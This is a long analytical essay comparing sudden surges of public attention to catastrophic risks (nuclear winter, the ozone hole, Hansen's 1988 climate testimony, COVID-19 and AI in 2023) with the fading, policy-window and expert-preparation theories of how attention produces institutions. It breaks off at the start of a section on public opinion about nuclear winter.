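# Sudden surges of attention to catastrophic risk: nuclear winter, the ozone hole, climate change and COVID-19 compared with AI in 2023

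## The five surges and how they can be compared

A surge of attention to a risk is a rise in news coverage, internet searches or official activity to far above the earlier level within weeks or months. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or ruin people across much of the world. Specialists may study such a risk and warn about it for years, while few other people notice, before an event suddenly brings it widespread news coverage.

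Five episodes since the early 1980s fit the description of a sudden surge of attention to catastrophic risk more or less well: nuclear winter in 1983, the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, James Hansen's climate testimony in 1988, COVID-19 in early 2020 and artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. New treaties, laws or official bodies followed most of them. Deciding whether the attention produced these institutions, and whether the earlier cases suggest that attention to AI will do the same, requires dates, documents and a fair amount of judgement.

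### What happened

Nuclear winter is the long spell of cold and dark that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The astronomer Carl Sagan, famous for his television series, described it on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. He and other scientists held a press conference the next day. The technical paper behind his article did not appear in *Science* until 23 December, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

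The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up to it and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone. Two scientists published this hypothesis in 1974, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention at 40*. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues) put the fall at the Halley Bay station at about 30 per cent.

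Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases trap heat, so the planet warms as people add more of them to the air. On 23 June 1988, during a heat wave and drought, James Hansen, the director of a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that this was already happening. Hansen (1988) testified in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that he was 99 per cent confident the warming of the previous thirty years was too large to be chance.

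COVID-19 is a disease caused by a new coronavirus that began spreading from Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. The Chinese authorities locked the city down on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. By the time it called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed.

The AI warnings concerned systems that might escape human control or give people the means to do enormous damage, up to human extinction. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and on 30 May more than 350 signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In November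 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

These episodes differ a good deal in how much harm anyone could point to when attention rose.

| Risk | Date of surge | Trigger | Had anyone observed harm? | First institution to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | October 1983 | Sagan's *Parade* article and the press conference | No, only a calculation | None specific to nuclear winter; the first major US–Soviet arms treaty afterwards was the INF Treaty on missiles, December 1987 |
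| Ozone depletion | May 1985 | British Antarctic Survey paper | Instruments had measured the ozone loss, but not illness from it | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
| Climate change | June 1988 | Hansen's testimony, during a heat wave | A warming trend, yes; the drought's link to it was unproven | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), first session November 1988 |
| COVID-19 | January–March 2020 | The spread of the disease and the first lockdowns | Yes, illness and deaths | Emergency laws and funds, from March 2020 |
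| AI | November 2022–November 2023 | ChatGPT's release, then two public warnings | Not of the catastrophic kind | UK Foundation Model Taskforce, April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute that November |

Even the question about harm is hard to answer with a plain yes or no. Hansen told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect", and the Associated Press put that caveat in the first sentence of its report, but other reporters blurred it. Many readers in the summer of 1988 took the drought to be the greenhouse effect at work, so the surge had some of the force of a visible disaster, although the science did not yet support that link. AI is hard to classify for a different reason. Chatbots were already spreading errors and raising disputes over copyright, but the signatories were warning about extinction, which people could not observe first and respond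 to afterwards.

### Triggers

The trigger of a surge is the event, publication or statement after which attention rose, and it need not be the deeper cause. Hansen had already given Congress much the same message in 1986 and in November 1987, but reporters gave him little space, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). Seven months later he was on the front pages. His testimony alone can't explain the difference. The heat also mattered. According to the institute, so did several years of stories about the ozone hole, nuclear winter and acid rain, which had got people used to the idea that human activity could damage the atmosphere.

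Some surges have no single trigger. For COVID-19, one could pick the Wuhan lockdown, the outbreak in Italy or the use of the word "pandemic", and the best choice probably varies by country. For AI, one could pick the release of ChatGPT or the extinction statement six months later. The choice determines which events count as coming before the surge. Britain announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, which makes it a response to the surge if ChatGPT was the trigger, but preparation if the extinction statement was.

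Preparation means the research, proposals, expert networks and negotiations that existed before the surge. Examples include the 1974 hypothesis about CFCs and the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

### Duration

The size and duration of a surge depend on what one counts. The American Institute of Physics reports that in the United States in 1988, newspaper articles on global warming rose tenfold over the previous year, while magazine articles in a standard index tripled between spring and autumn. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 38 per cent in 1981 to 58 per cent in September 1988. Attention during the same episode could therefore have lasted by one of these measures and collapsed by another.

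People can agree with a statement in a poll without paying much attention to its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the extinction statement when a pollster put it to them in July 2023. Similarly, in the early 1980s nearly two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that the climatic effects of carbon dioxide were a somewhat or very serious problem, but the American Institute of Physics judges that most of them would never have raised the subject themselves.

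It is also unclear which aspects of AI people were paying attention to. An article about ChatGPT in 2023 might have been about homework, jobs, misinformation or the end of humanity. Critics at the time complained that talk of human extinction was crowding out the other topics. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises at some length, called for an end to talk of AI doomsday while there were present risks to deal with. A count of all AI coverage would combine the two sides of that dispute.

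### Institutions

In this comparison, an institution is a treaty, law, agency, fund, assessment body or regular meeting created to deal with a risk. An assessment body is a standing group that reviews the science of a risk for governments. The comparison is complicated because an institution may start after a surge but result from plans people made before it.

Both the ozone and the climate cases have this problem. Governments adopted a framework treaty on ozone, the Vienna Convention, on 22 March 1985. The British Antarctic Survey's paper appeared in *Nature* on 16 May, according to a University of York notice of its fortieth anniversary. The treaty therefore came eight weeks before the discovery that people often credit for it. The conference that adopted UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) also passed a resolution that asked for a working group to continue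 drafting a further agreement to control CFCs and authorised a diplomatic conference to adopt it "if possible in 1987". That agreement, the Montreal Protocol, followed in September 1987.

The IPCC, which reviews climate science for the world's governments, first met on 9–11 November 1988, less than five months after Hansen testified. But the executive council of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, had already agreed in WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988) that such a panel "should be established". The council met on 7–16 June, according to records annexed to an early report by the IPCC (1989), and Hansen testified a week after the session closed.

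The council had already asked for an intergovernmental body the year before. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, dates the request to June 1987, and Skodvin (2022), in *Origin and Design*, dates it to May. Either date is a year too early for the hot summer to have played a part.

### Counterfactual claims

The claim that a surge produced an institution is counterfactual, meaning that it is about what would have happened without the surge. One example is the claim that there would be no IPCC without the summer of 1988. This is very probably false, given the dates above, and Agrawala rejects it outright, though he allows that the events of that summer may have raised interest in the panel once it existed.

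That allowance matters because most of the interesting counterfactual claims are about degree, such as whether a treaty would have been weaker, taken longer or attracted fewer countries without the attention. Dated documents help much less with these claims. The 1985 resolution on CFCs proves that governments intended to keep negotiating and had a year in mind. It doesn't settle how deep the cuts would be, and it records that the existing working group had been unable to finish a draft. All of this is compatible with the American Institute of Physics's view that public interest in the ozone hole forced governments to act. The documents rule out little beyond the claim that nothing was under way before May 1985.

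For nuclear winter, there is no draft plan that can be dated, only the word of the people involved. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) reports that both Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev named the research as a major factor in the deep cuts to nuclear arsenals that they began in the 1980s. Their word is better evidence than a historian's guess, but it is still weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Leaders have reasons to credit scientists in public, and neither man could have known how many warheads he would have given up if Sagan had kept quiet.

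### What five chosen cases cannot show

These five cases qualify because attention surged, the danger was global, and specialists had foreseen at least some version of it. Nuclear winter fits the last criterion least well, because the finding was new in 1983, although warnings about nuclear war were not. The cases also differ usefully in whether harm was visible and in what happened afterwards. Choosing cases because attention surged, which social scientists call selecting on the outcome, limits what the comparison can show.

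Studying only cases where attention surged cannot show how often warnings catch on. That would require including the many warnings that failed, such as Hansen's testimony in 1986 and 1987. There is also no baseline for testing whether surges help to create institutions, which would require checking whether institutions are rarer where there was no surge. The Vienna Convention complicates that idea, because governments signed it before the ozone hole was news.

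Memory also biases any list of famous surges. If people remember surges partly for their results, the list will make surges look more productive than they are. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that future warming could be catastrophic, and the story made the front page of the *New York Times* and national television. By 1984 coverage of global warming was dropping again. Hardly anyone now lists this episode among the great surges of attention, quite possibly because so little came of it.

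Having only five cases also limits the comparison. Suppose that only three yes-or-no features decided what a surge achieves: whether harm was visible, whether a plan was ready, and whether a cheap remedy existed. Those features combine in eight ways. Five cases can't cover all eight, so almost any pattern found in them will have a rival that fits just as well.

The five surges amount to fewer than five independent cases. Three of them, over nuclear winter, the ozone hole and climate change, fell within less than five years, and Warrilow (2017) describes worries about all three growing side by side in the mid-1980s. Many people confused the ozone hole with global warming. Some of the same officials were also involved. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, went straight from the Vienna Convention to pressing for a similar one on climate. The 1988 surge over climate change was partly a consequence of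 the surges in 1983 and 1985, so it cannot serve as an independent test of the same idea.

A handful of cases can refute sweeping claims. The IPCC was established after a surge of attention to climate change, but its documented origins predate that surge, which disproves the rule that whatever follows a surge must result from it. Studying a single case closely can also show how attention reached decision-makers, or failed to, and the findings may apply to other risks even where the averages do not.

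AI is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its surge is recent. Forty years after the Vienna Convention, the International Ozone Commission (2025) reported clear signs that the ozone layer is recovering, but only three years have passed since the Bletchley summit. An assessment of Hansen's surge after three years, in the summer of 1991, would have included the IPCC and its first report but missed the UN climate convention, which governments signed in 1992.

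## Three views of what a surge of attention achieves

How long to wait before judging a surge depends on what one expects it to achieve. Scholars have proposed three main views since the early 1970s, mostly while studying American domestic politics rather than global threats. On the fading view, the public loses interest before anyone has solved the problem, so a surge achieves much less than people hope at its height. On the window view, a surge opens a short period in which governments can make changes that were previously out of reach. On the preparation view, experts and negotiators do most of the work before the surge, which mainly affects when governments act.

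Hardly anyone holds one of these views in a pure form. Proponents of each conceded a good deal to the other two, and some of the most useful evidence is in those concessions.

### The fading view

The classic version comes from the American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Concern about pollution had risen very quickly in the United States, much faster than the environment itself had changed. Downs concluded that public alarm over most "crises" in American life had less to do with real conditions than with a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. He called it the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages, which he thought almost always came in the same order:

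1. **Pre-problem.** Something is badly wrong, and a few experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public finally took an interest.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic series of events, such as the American city riots of 1965 to 1967, wakes people up. They are frightened, but also confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon, partly because voters press politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.
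3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually see that a real solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people like having them.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others are simply bored. By then another problem has usually reached the second stage.
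5. **Post-problem.** The issue enters a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

People lose interest mostly because of the third stage, when they discover that solving the problem would require them to give something up. Downs accepted that technology could sometimes remove a problem's bad effects without anyone giving up much except money, but he thought this was seldom true of the most pressing problems. His theory therefore gives a reason to expect a surge of attention to achieve more when a cheap technical remedy is available.

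Downs also thought that only some problems went through the cycle. Those that did generally had three features. First, most people suffered from the problem much less than some minority did. He had in mind poverty, crime and unemployment, each of which hurt millions of Americans but usually less than 15 per cent of the population. Second, the suffering came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem was not exciting in itself, or no longer was. Excitement mattered because much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment" (Downs, quoted in Simonpoli 2023, a student guide for the London School of Economics).

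Catastrophic risks don't fit this account neatly. A nuclear war would hurt nearly everyone, and carbon dioxide keeps accumulating after the public notices it, so conditions need not be at their worst in the first stage. But Downs's reason for the first condition was that people who aren't suffering from a problem have nothing to keep reminding them of it, which is true of almost everyone before a catastrophe. If he was right, attention to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone should fade even faster than attention to poverty, and attention to an epidemic already under way should last longer. This stretches his argument, since he was writing only about domestic American problems.

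Downs was less pessimistic about results than his reputation suggests. Governments may create agencies, programmes and policies while interest is high, and he wrote that these "almost always persist and often have some impact". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in its War on Poverty. It was still running in 1972 and had some successful programmes, but it had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. Downs also argued that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort on average than problems the public has yet to discover.

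Congress replaced the office in this example with a smaller agency in 1975 and closed that agency in 1981. Head Start, the preschool programme that began there, outlived both. An institution can disappear while much of its work continues elsewhere, so checking only whether the original body still exists could lead someone to underestimate or overestimate what lasted.

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, explained the decline differently. They treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other places where people discuss problems each have a limited "carrying capacity". A front page has room for only so many stories and a committee has only so many days for hearings, so problems compete for space. Attention to a problem builds up so fast because a story in one place can prompt discussion in another. To hold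 that attention, the people promoting the problem have to keep it dramatic. According to *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, they also have to keep finding new ways of presenting it, because audiences tire of the same message.

Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the resulting hierarchy of problems. A few get a great deal of attention, a larger number get some because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them in public view, and most get little or none. On this account, a problem can lose its place because a more dramatic one has appeared, without anyone having learned what a solution would cost. A fall in coverage is therefore poor evidence that people have changed their minds about the danger.

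Competition can't be the whole explanation. If earlier stories about the ozone hole and nuclear winter helped Hansen get attention in 1988, attention to one risk can help another as well as crowd it out. Downs allowed for this, noting that parts of an old problem might become attached to whichever new problem was dominating the news.

A common complaint is that the approach describes a pattern without explaining it. Nisbet (2006) objected that researchers had done little to specify or test the social mechanisms behind attention cycles, and proposed several, including lobbying of the media and journalists' need for a story. Downs's own example, the environment, also provides some evidence against a simple reading of him. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of about a decade of opinion polls, found that pollution had largely dropped off the list of problems Americans named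 as the biggest, but that support for protecting the environment had lasted.

A defender of Downs can reply, fairly it seems, that he predicted this: intense interest passes, but general concern stays higher than it was. But that makes the fading view a much weaker reason for pessimism, because lasting public support and a surviving agency may be enough to achieve something. The view's remaining claim is that the effort will fall short once people see how much it costs.

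### The window view

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why officials take up some proposals and ignore others. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on panel interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mainly on health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. The garbage can model is an earlier model of universities and similar organisations, in which problems and solutions exist separately until they meet by chance.

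Kingdon described three "streams" in government, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains all the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and worked-out solutions, which people inside and outside government may have been developing for years. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and whatever else affects officials' willingness to act. When a policy window opens, people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs have a chance to join the three streams by persuading officials that their favoured solution addresses the current problem.

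Suppose an engineer has spent ten years arguing for a state law on dam inspections. She has a finished draft and knows what it would cost. Then a dam fails in a year when the governor wants an achievement to show voters. She has perhaps a few months to get the law passed. If the dam had failed before she had a draft, or under a governor who had promised to cut regulation, the state would probably have paid for repairs without passing the law.

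The solution comes before the attention in this account, which Kingdon thought was normal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that this is because officials' attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to consider the options from scratch. They add that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. Kingdon compared these windows to launch windows in space flight, where a crew that misses one has to wait for the next alignment. Brunner (2008) concludes from the comparison that agendas depend on chance as well as power. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) is an attempt to turn this literature into practical advice, with four strategies for officials who want a proposal adopted.

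Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied a similar idea to longer periods. In their account, most policy stays much the same for years because a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups manages it with little public attention. When someone pushes for change, others in the circle push back. This is negative feedback, which is also how a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. Every so often outsiders take notice, describe the problem in a new way and attract more outsiders. This positive feedback can overturn a settled arrangement quickly. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* argues that the two processes alternately create, destroy and reshape the institutions of government.

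Policy moves in jerks, according to Jones and Baumgartner's *The Politics of Attention* (2005), because governments have plenty of information and have to choose which problems to look at. They can neglect a slowly worsening problem for a long time and then do a great deal at once. This changes what it means for attention to fade. Most policy gets little attention most of the time, and an agency that a government set up during a burst of enthusiasm may run things for decades while hardly anyone outside watches. A surge can evidently destroy institutions as well as create them. Baumgartner and Jones's earlier book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), uses American nuclear power as an example. Enthusiasm in the early years left behind powerful bodies that promoted the industry, and a later wave of criticism broke their control.

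Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events that set off such changes. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms an identifiable place or group, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to it. By his definition, the public and policymakers also learn of the event at about the same time. This timing is important because officials and industries have little chance to prepare their version of the story, and opponents of the existing policy can suddenly get a hearing.

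Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers with ideas about reducing future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable community at the time, and congressional debate about them dealt much more with relief for victims. A disaster seems to do more for prevention when people are already working on prevention, which is consistent with the preparation view.

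A sceptic will object that windows are easy to find in hindsight, because a law's passage can be taken as proof that the window was open, and its failure as proof that the window had closed or one of the streams was missing. Loose definitions make this worse. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis quote an earlier review which found that researchers used the same vocabulary without sharing definitions. They also counted 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's work or later accounts of it, of which only 334 applied the framework in earnest.

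They reply that researchers have begun to agree on hypotheses and on what to measure. That helps, but many applications don't substitute for a risky prediction. For historical cases, a reasonable safeguard is to use evidence from before the outcome about whether a proposal existed, whether it was workable and whether the officials in charge had any reason to want it.

### A test on US federal organisations

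An older study, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985), avoided some of these difficulties by counting how often the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Peters and Hogwood found 2,071 such events between March 1933 and July 1982 in the *United States Government Manual*, and sorted them by policy area and decade. To measure public concern, they used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Twelve of the policy areas came up in the answers.

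Almost every area had at least one clear peak in organisational activity. The environment had the sharpest, with two-thirds of its organisational changes in the last period, from 1970 to mid-1982. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of the twelve areas, and in the decade after in four. It peaked before public concern only in social welfare. Peters and Hogwood saw limited support in this pattern for the idea that government responds to the public.

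One of the twelve comparisons, commerce, looks like a mistake. They put its organisational peak in the 1930s and say this was a decade after the peak in public concern, which would put that peak in the 1920s, but their polls begin in 1935. Without commerce, the organisational peak came in the same decade as the peak in concern in seven of eleven areas and in the next decade in three, which doesn't change the overall result much. The link is weaker for new organisations alone. By their count, the creation of organisations peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, in the next decade in four and in the previous decade in three, although their tables disagree about some of the dates.

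They also checked Downs's claim that problems get more effort after a peak than before it. Across five policy areas, they found that activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade. The periods they compared were of different lengths, which weakens the support this gives to the view that surges have lasting effects. Transport had 19 organisational changes in the 1940s and 20 in the 1950s, before its peak in the 1960s, and 22 in the twelve and a half years after that decade. Its yearly rate was therefore slightly lower after the peak than in the two decades before. Welfare and defence did show clear rises.

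Decades are also a very coarse measure for surges that may last a few months. Even if concern and activity peaked in the same decade, the activity might have come first. Peters and Hogwood admitted that counting organisations has problems too. Governments can move offices around without changing what they do, and the US Army Corps of Engineers had greatly changed its approach to the environment with little change to its structure.

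Still, the study counts against the idea that governments do nothing and let public concern pass. It also exposed a gap in Downs's account, which never made clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government has responded. If they realise it afterwards, the programmes already have staff and beneficiaries who will defend them. A government that acts quickly, during the second stage, may therefore create programmes that outlast the public's concern.

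### The preparation view

The preparation view draws most on the work of the political scientist Peter Haas, although he wrote about international cooperation in general and not about surges of attention. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) asked how governments work out what they want when they don't understand the problem. He answered that they often turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to knowledge that matters for policy.

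An epistemic community is a group of experts who also share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project in which they apply their skills. They need not be natural scientists. The special issue's subjects included the management of whaling, food aid, banking regulation and the economic settlement after the Second World War.

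Haas summed up the process as uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Officials face a problem they can't understand on their own, such as a threat to the ozone layer. Experts tell them how it works and what different policies would probably do. This can change what officials believe their country's interests are before they start bargaining with other countries. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can keep influencing policy. Officials in one country may also persuade those in another, so that their governments adopt similar policies.

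If this is right, experts have already decided what the problem is and which remedies deserve discussion by the time most people hear of it. Adler (1992) made a similar argument about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In his account, the ideas of American arms control specialists became the US government's basis for negotiation and the starting point for the agreement.

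Haas did give shocks a role. He wrote that officials don't always realise how little they understand, and that it often takes a crisis to overcome habit and send them to the experts. They may then keep relying on those experts after the crisis has passed. He also wrote that an epistemic community can sometimes produce the shock itself, when its findings reach the news and put pressure on policymakers. Scientists set off the surges of 1983, 1985 and 1988, which complicates any attempt to divide the credit between the experts' work and the surge of attention.

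The preparation view goes somewhat further than Haas by saying that the surge mainly affects timing. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his study of the ozone case, he argued that experts had influenced both the timing and the strictness of the rules, which leaves less for the surge to explain. Elsewhere he cautioned that powerful states and domestic politics limit what experts can do.

Figures in Haas's introduction suggest how institutions could multiply without continuing public alarm. About 70 independent countries had some 850 ministries in 1950, and by 1975 about 140 countries had 2,500. Between 1972 and 1982, while Americans largely stopped naming pollution as one of the biggest problems, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment or natural resources. Many governments were copying Western ones, as he noted, so an earlier surge in the West may have had delayed effects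 elsewhere. It seems unlikely, though, that each of the 118 countries needed a new surge.

Researchers may have mostly studied the experts who got their way. This would again be selection on the outcome, since experts who wanted a treaty and never got one are much less likely to be studied. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of the research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

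Haas's contributors tried to guard against this by comparing officials' beliefs over time and by comparing countries with and without an active expert community. They also included cases in which experts had less influence. In his study of postwar economic planning, John Ikenberry found that experts could agree only on matters well away from political controversy.

A further difficulty, which Haas himself stated, is that politics tends to decide the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts divide into camps. He also acknowledged that earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had, at best, slight and short-lived influence. The preparation view is therefore most convincing for problems on which specialists largely agree. Adler's case suggests that the agreement need not be complete, since the arms control community was several factions with some common ground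 and common opponents, but nobody seems to have worked out how much agreement is enough.

### Where the views disagree

The window and preparation views are closely related. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, fitted epistemic communities into Kingdon's framework, and Kingdon had always said that a window was useless without a proposal. The table gives the answers that seem to follow from each view, though individual scholars would qualify some of them.

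| Question | Fading view | Window view | Preparation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a surge need observed harm? | Not to begin, but attention should fade sooner without it | Harm helps a great deal, though a striking sign of future harm may do | No, a convincing finding from experts can be enough |
| Must attention last for institutions to last? | No, but they will get too little support to solve the problem | No, if officials settle the important terms in time | No, if experts have a secure place in government |
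| Would the institutions have come anyway? | Often not, since governments create them at the peak | Not for years, and perhaps never | Probably, at a different time |

Settling the question about harm would require comparing two risks for which experts were equally well prepared, only one of which had hurt anybody. If governments acted only on the risk that had hurt people, that would support the window view, at least in Birkland's version. Similar action on both would favour the preparation view. The fading view would gain support if attention rose equally high in both cases but collapsed much sooner where nobody had been hurt. Real cases will never match this neatly, and the risks with visible victims may also have the most experts working on them.

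An institution could survive a drop in attention under all three views, so survival alone does little to show whether attention must last. Changes in its money, staff and legal powers over the ten years or so after coverage drops would be more informative. An agency that keeps its name while its budget shrinks would fit Downs's account. One that keeps the powers it got at the peak, but gains few others, would fit the window view. One that grows stronger while hardly anyone is watching would support the preparation view, provided that experts, rather than another surge of attention, brought about the change.

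The content of a law matters as well as its passage. Lavertu gives the example of the Dodd–Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The public paid attention long enough for the law to pass, but it had few specifics and left much to officials, who would write the detailed rules later. The financial industry was well organised and had strong reasons to stay interested. In such cases, the window may close before much of the policy is decided.

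The hardest question is whether the institutions would have been created without the surge. Under both the window view and the preparation view, we would expect a proposal to predate the surge, so the useful evidence is how far it had progressed before the public noticed. If negotiators already had a draft, a date and enough support, and the final agreement stayed close to the draft, the preparation view explains the outcome better. If the proposal had been stuck for years and governments revived and strengthened it within months of the surge, the window view is the better explanation. The fading view would gain support if governments created something new at the height of the alarm, then refused to pay for it once they saw the cost.

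Comparing countries could also help. If governments with the same expert advice but much less news coverage adopted similar rules at about the same time, the coverage probably made little difference. But those governments might have been following a country where coverage was heavy, which is quite likely with treaties.

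## Nuclear winter, 1983: a warning based on a calculation

Of the five cases, nuclear winter is the hardest test of whether people will act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Scientists could not measure it without a nuclear war, so they relied on calculations based on educated guesses about how cities would burn.

### How burning cities could cool the planet

The idea of nuclear winter began with a dust storm that was covering the whole of Mars when the American spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived in late 1971. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the upper air and left the ground much colder than usual. In his *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) recalled that he and two NASA colleagues, James Pollack and Brian Toon, then calculated how much volcanic eruptions should cool the Earth. Their answers, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. Nuclear explosions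 at ground level also throw up dust, so they were an obvious subject to study next.

*Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, had asked the chemist Paul Crutzen for an article on what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. He and John Birks also looked at the fires, and the smoke turned out to matter more than the ozone loss. In June 1982 they reported that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil fields would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99%. The smoke would probably last for weeks, and they expected many survivors to starve, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a University of Chicago master's paper on how the media presented nuclear disaster in 1983.

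Heat from nuclear fireballs sets cities and forests alight, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and fuel tanks. The smoke is blackest where oil, tar, rubber and plastics are burning. Winds spread it over thousands of kilometres within a few weeks. Because black smoke absorbs sunlight, the air around it warms while the ground below turns dark and cold. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so smoke that gets there can stay for months. If this happens in the growing season, crops fail and people who survived the bombs go hungry.

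Even the Pentagon accepted the theory in outline. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), the defence secretary's report to Congress, described fairly general agreement that a major attack could have effects of this kind. The disagreement was about how large they would be.

Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, joined Sagan, Toon, Pollack and Thomas Ackerman to estimate that. Other scientists call their paper TTAPS, after the authors' initials. They ran a computer model for several dozen imaginary wars. The baseline war released 5,000 megatons, equal to five billion tons of TNT and well under half of what the superpowers had deployed. A fifth of it fell on cities and industry. Average temperatures in the model dropped to minus 23 degrees Celsius after three weeks and took about three months to rise above freezing, according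 to Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a long critique by Howard Maccabee, a doctor and advocate of civil defence. (Sagan gave *Parade* readers a figure of minus 25 for land away from the coasts.)

To estimate the amount of smoke, the team multiplied four numbers: the area on fire, the amount of fuel per unit of area, the share of the fuel that burned, and the share of the burned fuel that turned into smoke. The result was 225 million tons. Errors in the four numbers also multiply, so if each were twice its true value, the total would be sixteen times the true amount.

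The most surprising result was that a small war of 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, produced cold and darkness almost as severe as in the baseline war if all of it exploded over cities. Most of the cooling in the model came from burning cities, and the baseline war had only about twice as many explosions over them. Maccabee also noticed that the team had assumed twice as much fuel for the small war, and more smoke from it, without giving a reason. This matters because Sagan's political argument relied on a low threshold for nuclear winter. In *Foreign Affairs*, he called for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a level at which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely.

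### A planned launch

Sagan and his colleagues worked to draw attention to their findings. In April 1983 they presented them to other scientists at an informal meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That month the organisers of an autumn conference hired a public relations firm, Porter Novelli, whose chairman later said the campaign cost $100,000, according to Reason. The firm found artists to paint the darkened Earth, sought television coverage and helped set up a satellite link with Moscow. The chairman thought the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the launch, had also helped, because the authorities restricted coverage of the fighting and reporters came home needing something else to write about.

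The conference opened in Washington on 31 October with about 500 participants and 100 media representatives, the day after the *Parade* article for ordinary readers appeared. The biologist Paul Ehrlich described how the cold would affect living things, and American and Soviet scientists compared findings over the satellite link for ninety minutes. The technical paper for scientists followed in *Science* in December, and the *Foreign Affairs* article for officials appeared that winter.

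Critics objected to publicising the result before the paper came out. Sagan had told *Parade* readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the work. That review was a real check, but outsiders could not examine the assumptions until nearly two months after the headlines.

The campaign explained the danger much better than it told people what they could do about it. *Parade* ran a box suggesting that readers write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. At the conference, an Indonesian member of parliament told Sagan that all his country could do was pray. Sagan answered that it could do a lot more, but in Powell's account he named nothing concrete.

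### Whether the public changed its mind

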